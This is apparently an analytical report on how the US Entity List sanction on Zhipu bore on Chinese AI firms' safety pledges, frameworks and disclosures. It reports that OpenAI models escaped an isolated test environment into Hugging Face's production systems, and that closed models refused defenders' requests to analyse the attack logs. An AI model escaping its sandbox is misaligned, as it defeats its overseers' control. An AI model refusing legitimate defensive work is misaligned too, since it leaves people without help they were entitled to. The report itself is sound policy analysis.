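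In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, told authors that it could not provide services such as peer review to organisations under US sanctions, and its handbook linked to a government database of them. The database included the BIS Entity List, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, so the policy would have excluded papers from Zhipu. The conference reversed the policy and apologised on 27 March, as Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, and said that the database was "significantly broader" than the restrictions it had to follow.

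NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only SDNs and those the conference reasonably believes represent or are affiliated with them. Being on the Entity List does not prevent Zhipu's researchers from submitting papers. The new text still attributes the SDN list to the State Department, although the Treasury maintains it, which suggests that institutions easily confuse these lists.

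The reversal came four days after the apparent ban became known, but the reaction in China lasted longer. The China Association for Science and Technology and the China Computer Federation withdrew funding for Chinese scientists to attend and called for a boycott, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Some Chinese scientists also declined invitations to help oversee peer review. Over-compliance by one American institution could thus reduce international contact even for researchers whose employers had never been on a US list.

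This somewhat supports the hypothesis that sanctions reduce participation, though the evidence concerns academic publishing and the trigger came 14 months after Zhipu's listing. The Huawei and NeurIPS cases do not establish that any safety organisation turned Zhipu away, but they make such a refusal plausible. A lack of joint work between Zhipu and American institutions would therefore be weak evidence that Zhipu itself was unwilling.

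### US limits on computing power in 2026

Chinese developers can rent American chips in data centres outside China, but a BIS rule restricting this took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. The same applies if the data centre serves companies whose ultimate parent is based in China, or companies from Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

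BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so each chip counts for about 15,800 units. Roughly 760 H200s would reach the threshold, a small cluster for a leading AI developer. BIS adds together linked data centres that function as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading work across them.

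The restriction also applies to chips that change use after export. An operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold needs a licence for the change. Data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert them. It exempted certain buyers headquartered in the United States.

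These limits apply to Zhipu because it is based in China, whether or not BIS lists it. Its unlisted Chinese rivals face the same restriction on overseas data centres. If Chinese developers release models more slowly in 2027 or have less computing power for safety tests, the November rule may be part of the reason, but the Entity List would not explain a slowdown they all shared. GLM-5.4 reached subscribers only four days after the rule took effect, which is too soon for it to be evidence either way.

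The January 2026 policy on H200s, by contrast, treats listed and unlisted Chinese companies unequally. It could leave Zhipu with less computing power than its rivals, and a company short of chips might use less of its capacity for testing. But writing a risk framework or publishing existing test results takes very little computing power.

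## What Zhipu and others said about the listing

Zhipu protested against the listing, but in its main public statements since then it has not cited the sanction as a reason to do less on safety. Almost a year later it was still presenting its Seoul signature to investors as a credential. These statements are good evidence of how Zhipu wanted customers, investors and officials to see it, but they reveal little about what its managers privately concluded from the sanction.

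### The statement of 15 January 2025

Zhipu replied on the day BIS announced the listing, in a statement that Geopolitechs reproduced in Chinese and English. The company strongly opposed the decision and said it had no factual basis. But it did not mention the military, the only subject of the US allegation, or offer evidence about its customers and research partners. Most of the statement is a short history of the company's models, from GLM-130B, released openly in 2022, to GLM-4-Plus in 2024.

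Zhipu also said that the listing would not materially affect its business, because it had all the core technology for large models. It did not discuss foreign chips, which a developer can still need even if it owns its training methods and code.

Zhipu's statement mentions safety in one sentence near the end. The company promised to keep taking part in global AI competition while "adhering to the highest safety standards" and to principles of fairness, transparency and sustainability, but it did not name a standard. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so the phrase could cover anything from tests for dangerous abilities to the protection of customers' data. Zhang (2025), in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist...*, reported the line as a description of what the company had always done, although in the original it is part of a promise about the future.

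Zhipu did not mention the Seoul commitments or the risk framework it had promised for the Paris summit, then less than four weeks away. Haste is a simple explanation, since Zhipu posted the statement late at night on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, mainly to reassure customers and partners. A safety pledge would also have been a poor answer to an allegation about military research. The omission could instead mean that Zhipu's managers no longer thought the pledge worth much, since a company under accusation might be expected to cite its best-known international credential. But they did not leave the Seoul commitments or attach conditions to them, though this was an obvious moment to do so in protest.

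### The prospectus

Zhipu discussed its addition to the Entity List in much more detail in the prospectus for its Hong Kong share offering, dated 30 December 2025. The offering valued the company at HK$51.8 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Hong Kong law can make a company and its directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus, which gives them a reason to check their facts and disclose bad news. This liability also encourages lawyers to warn of every conceivable problem, so a gloomy tone does not by itself show that managers were worried.

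In a copy of the document that saranormous posted online, Zhipu warned that export controls, sanctions and investment restrictions could materially harm its business. It confirmed that the ten entries on the Entity List were the company itself and nine subsidiaries. Zhipu said it had introduced measures to comply with the export rules, but it gave no assurance that the measures would be sufficient or that staff would follow them strictly. It also said it could not rule out further sanctions, and it mentioned the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that aimed to stop Chinese companies from using cloud services to reach restricted American technology.

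The directors nevertheless reported no material harm so far and expected none in the near future. They gave a different reason from the press statement, saying that the company had not relied on any item subject to the US export rules between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2025. Their forecast also assumed that the United States would not widen the restrictions or list more companies in the group. Zhipu had attached no such condition when it denied a material effect in January.

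The listing had one financial cost that Zhipu had not mentioned in January. The US rule on outbound investment would ordinarily have required American investors only to notify their government when investing in a company doing Zhipu's work. Because Zhipu was on the Entity List, the rule instead prohibited them from buying its shares before public trading began, unless an exemption applied. Zhipu warned that this could limit its fundraising and depress its share price. The ban did not cover shares already trading on the exchange.

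Elsewhere in the prospectus, Zhipu wrote that AI handled wrongly could lead to "grave harm, even catastrophe". It promised safety mechanisms that would keep its models predictable and controllable "under all conditions". It also promised to reduce biased output and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), protect people's private information and guard them against manipulation. It said it would work with governments, industry and international organisations on global rules, and that it had signed the Seoul commitments "together with the world's leading AI companies". It also said it was the only Chinese company recognised in the 2024 AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation.

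Zhipu associated itself with the Seoul commitments by name almost a year after BIS added it to the Entity List, in a document for which it could be held to account. This is fairly strong evidence that it had not publicly abandoned them. It also gives some support to the hypothesis that a sanctioned company has a reason to show investors its safety credentials. But any AI developer selling shares to the public would want to look responsible, whether or not it was on the Entity List.

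The passage is much weaker evidence that Zhipu was keeping the commitments. The company summarised them as managing risks, being accountable and being suitably transparent, the three headings of the Seoul text. It left out risk thresholds and the promises to publish a framework and not to release a model that is too dangerous. It did not say there whether it had published a framework. It described testing with hostile prompts and giving updates to a small group of users first. But it presented the prompts as checks on robustness, fairness and compliance with rules, and did not mention testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

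Legal liability does little to make such general promises more credible, because an investor would struggle to prove them false. In its more careful risk warnings, Zhipu said it could not assure investors that its measures against misuse would always work, which is hard to reconcile with control "under all conditions".

Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the net proceeds on research and development of general-purpose models and to divide the rest equally among its model platform, partnerships and investments, and general corporate purposes. The plan had no separate item for safety. The research budget may have included some safety work, so the plan does not show whether Zhipu intended to fund any.

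### Forecasts and commentary

Two days after the announcement, the regulatory news service MLex predicted that the listing would probably affect business confidence and international cooperation (*Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation*, 2025). It saw the sanction as a sign that Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government could hurt the company as well as help it.

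The prediction about confidence now looks wrong, given how much money Zhipu has raised since. The prediction about cooperation is harder to judge because cooperation includes joint research and trade as well as safety. In the prospectus, Zhipu warned that universities might not continue their joint laboratories with it, but it did not connect this risk with the listing. It mentioned partnerships with universities around the world, but the close collaborators it named, including Tsinghua and Zhejiang University, were all in China. Foreign partners may have withdrawn, or Zhipu may never have had many. On safety pledges, there was early evidence against the forecast, because MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments three weeks later.

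Geopolitechs quoted an unnamed Chinese blogger on WeChat who saw the listing as containment. The blogger thought the Americans had decided they had to block companies like Zhipu and had deliberately chosen when to do it. The end of Biden's term is a simpler explanation for the timing. TechCentral, a South African news site, described the listing as another last-minute measure by the outgoing administration, which issued new rules on advanced chips at about the same time. Those rules do support the blogger's broader point that the United States was trying to slow Chinese AI.

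The blogger concluded that China urgently needed its own technology and that Zhipu could survive as Huawei had. This advice was about supplies and did not include leaving international safety pledges. One blogger's opinion does not show what Chinese AI companies thought. But if Zhipu's managers shared the blogger's view that the company was listed because of its success, they would have had little reason to expect better safety work to get the listing lifted.

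### Tang Jie and the "open-source shield"

By July 2026, Zhipu was making a more distinctive argument about safety. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) described an internal memo, seen by Bloomberg, in which Tang Jie wrote that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible rather than controlled by a select few. He argued that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, and that technological barriers cannot provide it.

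The founder of a large company has to expect that an internal memo may reach the press, so Tang's memo may not be much closer to his private opinion than a press release would be. It is also unclear whether the barriers he had in mind were US export controls or the closed models of American labs. Popa pointed to a third possibility, citing a Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open models. Such limits would have directly threatened Zhipu, so Tang may have been arguing with the Chinese government as much as with the US government.

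汪 reported that Zhipu published a post later that month about "the closed-source spear and the open-source shield". The post concerned an incident at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one not yet released, broke out of an isolated environment during a safety test and entered Hugging Face's production systems. The site's security team then had to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, but commercial closed models refused to help because the logs contained real attack code and sensitive credentials.

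Zhipu said Hugging Face's team ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did in hours what might otherwise have taken days. The attack data and credentials never left Hugging Face's systems. Zhipu concluded that openness means not only publishing weights but also letting users run a model themselves whenever they need it, with real control over it.

The incident illustrates a benefit of open models, since the closed models' refusals were meant to stop attackers but obstructed the defenders. But an attacker can also download GLM-5.2 and run it without monitoring. One incident, chosen by a company that benefits when more people use its models, isn't enough to show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers.

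Neither Tang's argument nor the post rejects the Seoul commitments, which contain no rule against open weights. Tang also named oversight as one source of safety. He and his company were mainly proposing a norm about who should have access to powerful models, while the Seoul signatories addressed when a model is too dangerous to release. A developer could accept both by publishing the weights of every model below its risk thresholds and withholding any above them.

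The two norms conflict when a model is so capable that broad access is itself dangerous. Neither Popa's account of the memo nor 汪's account of the post explains what Zhipu would do with such a model. Without a limit on releasing such models, a company could use the argument for openness to justify releasing any model.

The argument is weak evidence that Zhipu was reacting to the sanction. Zhipu had published the weights of GLM-130B in 2022, before it signed the Seoul commitments and well before the listing, so in 2026 it was defending a long-standing practice. The listing may have made the argument more attractive to Zhipu because American suppliers could no longer freely serve it, but the company had commercial reasons to make the argument anyway.

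### State media on safety and "blockades"

Chinese state media have gone further and accused Americans of using safety to hold China back. Ma (2026) made this case in December in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Ma objected to a remark by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei that the US industry should not pause AI development unless China joined a global pause. A commentator surnamed Zhang accepted that AI risks deserved serious attention, but criticised the use of a "security" narrative to push for technological blockades and entrench a dominant position.

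This was the view of a newspaper and the commentators it chose. Ma quoted no AI company that shared it, and the article did not mention Zhipu or the Entity List. The accusation also fits Zhipu's case poorly, because BIS did not claim that the company's models were unsafe.

In the same article, Ma praised Chinese developers for tightening their own rules. MiniMax, for example, had withheld some abilities from the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said such measures showed that Chinese companies were responsible and did not mean they were abandoning open source. Hostility to American talk of safety need not discourage safety work in China, since a company can restrict a dangerous model and still receive praise in the state press, especially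 if it presents the decision as its own.

### Whether Zhipu has linked the listing to safety work

No Zhipu official appears to have publicly connected the listing with the company's participation in safety norms. In its prospectus, Zhipu discussed the sanction among its business risks and the Seoul commitments among its principles, but did not link them. Tang's reported remarks about barriers come closest to making a connection, but they do not mention the Entity List.

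This silence is equally consistent with a loss of interest in safety norms and with the listing having made no difference. A company that had lost interest would have little reason to say so, because investors would ask why it still advertised its signature and foreign customers might trust its models less. A statement about a particular decision would be more informative, for example if an official said that Zhipu had delayed its risk framework because of the sanction, or that an American evaluator had cancelled a joint test.

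## Who signed before and after January 2025

Chinese companies on the Entity List have still signed a domestic safety pledge, and two more Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments about three weeks after BIS listed Zhipu. But these signatures are weak evidence of willingness, because companies give up little by signing and Zhipu has had almost no opportunity to sign an international pledge since its listing.

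### The Seoul list

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 signatories that the UK government announced in May 2024, although the organisers had approached others. It was still the only known Chinese signatory on 28 January 2025, according to Singer. On 7 February the UK government added four companies: MiniMax and 01.AI from China, and Nvidia and Magic from the United States. MiniMax makes chatbots that play characters and language models that handle several kinds of media, according to MLex, and its investors include Alibaba and Tencent. 01.AI specialises in open-source language models. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, is a former Google and Microsoft executive.

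Neither Chinese company appears to have said when it decided to sign, and the UK technology ministry did not respond to MLex's requests for comment. The circumstances suggest that the discussions began before the listing. Both companies had already made public safety promises by signing the Chinese industry commitments on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The British government updated the Seoul list only 23 days after the BIS announcement, and eight of those days fell in China's New Year holiday. It added all four companies at once, on the last Friday before the Paris summit, so it may have gathered their agreement over several weeks and held the names back for the summit.

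A late decision is still possible. The text was ready, the pledge was voluntary, and a summit gives companies a reason to decide quickly.

If MiniMax and 01.AI agreed before 15 January, their signatures are weaker evidence of how Chinese firms reacted to the sanction. They would still be some evidence, because managers who had concluded from Zhipu's case that Western safety initiatives were worthless then had about three weeks to withdraw quietly before anyone published their companies' names. But going through with an existing plan takes less conviction than making a new one, so the signatures are mainly evidence that the listing did not cause an immediate retreat.

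No company seems to have joined since. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted four additions to the original 16 signatories in the March 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and gave the same number in the December version. In June 2026 the UK government's page for the commitments still showed 7 February 2025 as its last update.

American, European and other Asian companies stopped joining at the same time as Chinese ones, which the Entity List cannot explain. The lack of new Chinese signatories is consistent with the sanction having reduced participation, but a more likely reason is that governments stopped promoting the pledge. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris summit's final statement, which mainly advocated AI development. Concordia AI judged that the summit had failed to produce concrete safety measures like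 those agreed at the two earlier summits.

METR's unchanged total also suggests that no company withdrew. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early 2025 index of company frameworks, lists Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the companies that had agreed to the commitments but not yet published a framework. Zhipu was still advertising its signature in December 2025, though staying on the list required nothing of it and leaving would have attracted attention.

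### The Chinese list

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) ends with the legal names of the first 17 signatories. At least six belonged to groups that BIS had already put on the Entity List. BIS listed Huawei in May 2019. It added Megvii, SenseTime and iFlytek that October, alleging that they had helped the Chinese government monitor and repress Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. BIS added the security software company Qihoo 360 in 2020 and Fourth Paradigm, which sells AI systems to businesses, in 2023.

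The table gives the date on which each company's signature became public.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | On the Entity List in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 21 May 2024 | 24 December 2024 | No; added in January 2025 |
| MiniMax | 7 February 2025 | 24 December 2024 | No |
| 01.AI | 7 February 2025 | 24 December 2024 | No |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 24 December 2024 | No |
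| Alibaba | Not signed | 24 December 2024 | No |
| Ant Group | Not signed | 24 December 2024 | No |
| Baidu | Not signed | 24 December 2024 | No |
| Tencent | Not signed | 24 December 2024 | No |
| Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business) | Not signed | 24 December 2024 | No |
| China Mobile | Not signed | 24 December 2024 | No |
| China Telecom's AI company | Not signed | 24 December 2024 | No |
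| Huawei | Not signed | 24 December 2024 | Since May 2019 |
| Megvii | Not signed | 24 December 2024 | Since October 2019 |
| SenseTime | Not signed | 24 December 2024 | Since October 2019 |
| iFlytek | Not signed | 24 December 2024 | Since October 2019 |
| Qihoo 360 | Not signed | 24 December 2024 | Since 2020 |
| Fourth Paradigm | Not signed | 24 December 2024 | Since 2023 |

Some groups signed through a subsidiary, as SenseTime did through a company in Shanghai, so the signatory may not be the legal entity that BIS named.

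Huawei had been on the Entity List for more than five years when it signed, so a long-standing US sanction does not prevent a firm from joining a Chinese safety pledge. The organiser was a think tank under China's industry ministry, and a company that depends on the ministry's goodwill has good reason to accept its invitation. US disapproval probably carries little stigma in that setting. These signatures therefore do not show that listed firms would join a pledge run by Western governments.

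None of the six listed firms has signed the Seoul commitments. This could mean that listed firms avoid international pledges or that the organisers avoid listed firms, but the numbers are too small to tell. If three signatories had been picked at random from these 17 companies, there would have been about a one-in-four chance that none was a listed firm. Some of the six were also unlikely candidates, because the Seoul commitments cover only the most advanced general-purpose models. Megvii is best known for face recognition and Qihoo 360 for security software.

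Some developers that BIS had not put on the Entity List did not sign the Chinese pledge either. Moonshot AI and Baichuan, two well-known makers of language models, are missing from the first 17 signatories, though their chief executives had spoken more strikingly about AI risk than most. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) reports that at a Beijing conference in June 2024, Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot's mentioned the possibility of a model having intentions of its own. Evidently, a company's leaders can worry about severe risks without the company signing a pledge, which is another reason not to read much into a signature.

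Concordia AI reported that five more companies had signed by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. ZTE had been on the Entity List for about a year, from 2016 to 2017. Companies were therefore still signing the pledge after Zhipu's listing. But none of the five is a leading developer of language models, so we can infer little from them about the firms most comparable to Zhipu.

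AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the "second round" of commitments that July. A reader disputed this in a comment, saying that the second round was the alliance's plan for future work and that no company had signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first version. Concordia AI's account fits the reader's better, since it describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17. The revised text, which the Chinese security news site Secrss reproduced in full, names no companies. DeepSeek's supposed absence is therefore poor evidence that it had backed away from its commitments.

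CAICT asked the signatories to send details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk, offering frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic as references. The replies could have revealed more than the signatures did. The deadline fell two months after Zhipu was added to the Entity List, so a full reply from Zhipu would have suggested that it was still willing to cooperate, at least in China. CAICT's published summaries are too generic to show what Zhipu sent.

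### Paris, New Delhi and Shanghai

The Chinese government continued to take part in international discussions of AI safety after the listing. Six days after the BIS announcement, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition over AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. In February China sent another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit as President Xi Jinping's special representative. It had sent only a vice minister to the first summit, at Bletchley in 2023. China also signed the Paris statement. Chinese companies thus had no obvious signal from Beijing to stay away, which makes it harder to argue that the sanction had discouraged them from taking part.

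The Paris summit produced no new company pledge on severe risks for Zhipu to accept or refuse. The closest thing was a reporting tool launched on 7 February by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Developers can use it to publish how they follow the G7's code of conduct. MLex named OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google among the participants. China does not belong to the G7 or the OECD, so a Chinese firm would have had little reason to take part even without the sanction.

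Companies made two new commitments at the India summit in February 2026, together called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One is to track how people adopt AI, and the other is to improve how well it works across languages and cultures. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers as signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* added Amazon and the Canadian company Cohere. No Chinese company appears to have signed.

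Several explanations for this do not involve the Entity List. The summit took place in the week of Chinese New Year, and TIME described China as almost absent from it. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led the delegation, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, an American think tank. Officials and academic experts accompanied him, including a researcher from I-AIIG, a Tsinghua institute. Fortune (2026) reported that India also used the summit to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains meant to counter Chinese AI. Zhipu's rivals that are not on the Entity List also seem to have been absent, so Zhipu's absence is not evidence that the sanction kept it away. Neither promise concerns dangerous models, so a company could decline both and still take severe risks seriously.

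Chinese companies would find it easiest to make a new promise at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which was the setting for the revised Chinese commitments in 2025. Just before that year's conference opened, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings led by Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists, issued a statement warning about losing control of AI. It called for red lines that others could verify and for safety assurances from developers. Six months after Zhipu's listing, Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, signed the statement alongside Dan Hendrycks, an American who runs the Center for AI Safety in the United States. Zhu signed as an individual, so his signature did not bind StepFun.

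The state dominated the 2026 conference, held from 17 to 20 July. Xi gave the keynote, and the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* discussed his speech, a new government initiative and the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Companies do not seem to have made a new pledge on severe risks at the conference.

Zhipu has therefore had almost no chance since February 2025 to join or refuse an international company pledge like the Seoul one. Its lack of new signatures on foreign pledges doesn't show whether its managers have turned against them or would gladly sign another.

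### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

In March 2025 BIS also added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research laboratory, to the Entity List. A large part of BAAI's work is bringing researchers together, which makes it a useful comparison with Zhipu. If a listing discourages contact about safety, the effect should be easier to see at BAAI than at a company that mainly sells models.

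Before the listing, BAAI was one of the main places where Chinese developers and foreign scientists discussed severe risks. In March 2024 it helped host a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants agreed on five red lines, under which AI systems should not replicate autonomously, seek power, assist weapons development, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. The heads of Baichuan and Moonshot made their remarks at BAAI's annual conference that June, where Zhipu's chief executive also pointed out that his company had signed the Seoul commitments. In February 2025 BAAI became a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

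BAAI kept that role after the listing, and in October 2025 AI Frontiers still described it as one of the association's leading technical organisations. Foreign scientists also kept coming. Yoshua Bengio spoke at BAAI's own conference in June 2025, and in July he joined Geoffrey Hinton and the American computer scientist David Patterson at an AI safety session that the association held in Shanghai. The International Dialogues also met in Shanghai that month. The choice of Shanghai over Beijing doesn't show that the organisers were avoiding BAAI, since they had already moved to Venice for their September 2024 meeting and Shanghai was convenient for people attending the World AI Conference.

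AI Frontiers nevertheless called BAAI's listing a particular obstacle to exchanges between the United States and China. It argued that it is unclear what contact is lawful on a technical subject like AI and that a listing is "sure to have a chilling effect". The Huawei and NeurIPS cases make this prediction reasonable, but AI Frontiers did not identify any cancelled meeting or project.

The concern goes beyond BAAI, because an American institute that is nervous about one listed member might avoid the whole association. Not all of them seem to have done so. Tsinghua University serves as the association's hub, and in July 2025 two of its research centres organised a workshop on AI emergencies with the Carnegie Endowment and others. Patterson's appearance also shows that a listed member's presence did not keep every American away.

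Public talks and policy workshops are the easiest kind of contact to continue under the export rules. BAAI's many events after March 2025 are good evidence that open discussion continued, but weak evidence about closer technical work, because neither side would normally have announced it if an American laboratory had decided against a joint technical project with BAAI.

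## Risk frameworks and disclosures the firms have published

Zhipu does not appear to have published the risk framework it promised in Seoul, and neither do MiniMax and 01.AI, the two Chinese companies that joined the pledge later. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, has published the most detailed framework from a Chinese AI company so far. Zhipu is the only one of the four that BIS has put on the Entity List, so the listing cannot fully explain which companies published a framework.

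### The missing Seoul frameworks

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, and none was Chinese. That left eight of the 20 signatories without a framework: the three Chinese companies, IBM and Inflection AI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. By this count, the five non-Chinese companies were also ten months past the February 2025 deadline. METR had to decide what qualifies as a framework, so some of the eight may have published a safety document that it left out.

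If the eight signatories that did not publish frameworks had been a random selection from the 20, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among them was about one in twenty. The Chinese companies therefore probably had something in common that made them less likely to publish. Being on the Entity List cannot have been the common factor, because MiniMax and 01.AI were not on it, though Zhipu's listing may have made those two more cautious.

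MiniMax and 01.AI also had a better excuse than Zhipu for not publishing a framework, because they joined only three days before the Paris summit. Nvidia and Magic joined the same day and did publish frameworks, but they may have prepared them before signing.

METR's count is a year old, so the evidence for 2026 is thinner. None of the three Chinese signatories appears to have published a framework since then. Zhipu advertised in its prospectus that it had signed the Seoul commitments, but did not mention a framework.

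Zhipu's deadline fell less than four weeks after the listing, so the sanction is a poor explanation for missing it. The sanction more plausibly explains why Zhipu has still not published in the nearly two years since. But the five non-Chinese companies had not published by December 2025 either, which suggests that a company can easily neglect this promise even when it is not under sanction.

Publishing a framework has also become a less useful sign of a company's willingness. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write a framework, follow it and post it on their websites, so an American company that publishes one in 2026 may simply be obeying the law.

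### Disclosures to CAICT and private tests

The Chinese industry commitments do not require a framework, and the summaries of 43 common practices that CAICT had published by July 2025 are a poor substitute. Readers cannot tell from them which company tests for what, how thorough each company's programme is, or whether any test has ever stopped a release.

The "second round" of commitments that month seems more likely to have been only a plan for future work than a round that DeepSeek stayed out of. If so, DeepSeek's December 2026 policy is a more public continuation of work it had already begun. If DeepSeek did stay out, the policy looks like a change of position.

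DeepSeek may have been doing more than it published. In September 2025, DigiTimes relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of severe risks. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the evaluation's scope and date remain unknown. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, contrasted Chinese firms' discretion with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money.

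If Chinese companies often test in private, a missing report is weak evidence that they did no tests, but it is still strong evidence about disclosure, which the Seoul signatories promised separately. To measure disclosure, SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine models, the results were available by the day of release. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

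The percentage probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are, because developers often release one model in several sizes and versions, and a small variant may not need its own tests for severe risks. The figure of nine is more worrying, because a developer that has already published a model's weights can no longer withhold them if a test goes badly.

These totals combine nine companies and almost six years, so they cannot show whether Zhipu disclosed less after January 2025 than before. That comparison would be the most direct test of the sanction's effect.

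### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework includes a rule for stopping and is a model for other developers to follow, but it does not bind any company.

The framework breaks a danger into three parts. The deployment environment is where the model runs and what it can reach. The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm, such as a criminal or the model itself. The enabling capability is the skill that would make the harm possible. For a cyberattack, these might be an AI agent with internet access, a criminal gang seeking a ransom, and the ability to find unknown software flaws.

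The breakdown helps a developer see where it can intervene, such as by cutting off the agent's internet access, blocking the gang's account or training the model to refuse. After an open-weight release, the developer can no longer control the environment or who uses the model, so its main protection is the limit on what the model can do.

Two lines divide risk into three zones. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks intolerable risk. In the green zone, below both lines, a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. In the red zone, it should suspend development, release or both.

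The red zone corresponds to the promise to halt in the Seoul commitments. CAICT left such a rule out of the revised Chinese commitments that same month, although people in China had worked one out.

The Shanghai framework came six months after BIS listed Zhipu, so the listing did not end Chinese interest in thresholds. But neither of the two organisations that wrote it depends on selling models, so the framework is better evidence about Chinese safety researchers than about the companies. The two organisations have since issued version 2.0, and DeepSeek's policy refers to its categories of red lines, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

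### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risks. The company reaffirmed that it would keep releasing open-weight models, under conditions set by the policy. It argued that openness helps research, lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves and lets users keep their data on their own systems.

DeepSeek will assess cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. According to 刘, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

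In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. For example, a model may be able to deceive people but show no tendency to do so unprompted. That is less reassuring for an open-weight model than for one on DeepSeek's own servers, because users can retrain the weights to change the model's tendencies.

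DeepSeek assesses its website and paid service separately from the release of weights, and approval for one does not cover the other. Before releasing weights, the company will test the model in all four areas without the filters that protect its online service.

This rule is sensible, but removing the filters only partly imitates what an attacker can do. The refusals DeepSeek trained into the model remain during such a test. A determined user could remove them with further training, so DeepSeek would also have to test a version without them to learn the full danger.

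DeepSeek compares a model with two groups of reference models: open-weight models, and the most advanced models, including those available only through a controlled service. It then assigns the model one of three tiers in each risk area, rather than tiering it by overall benchmark rank, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is mediocre on average can therefore still be in the top tier for cyberattacks.

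- **L1:** The model is below the strongest open-weight reference model. DeepSeek may offer it online and release the weights once it passes the ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the most advanced models. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to a red line and meet further conditions before releasing the weights.
- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the most advanced models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if the red-line analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company records that finding internally.

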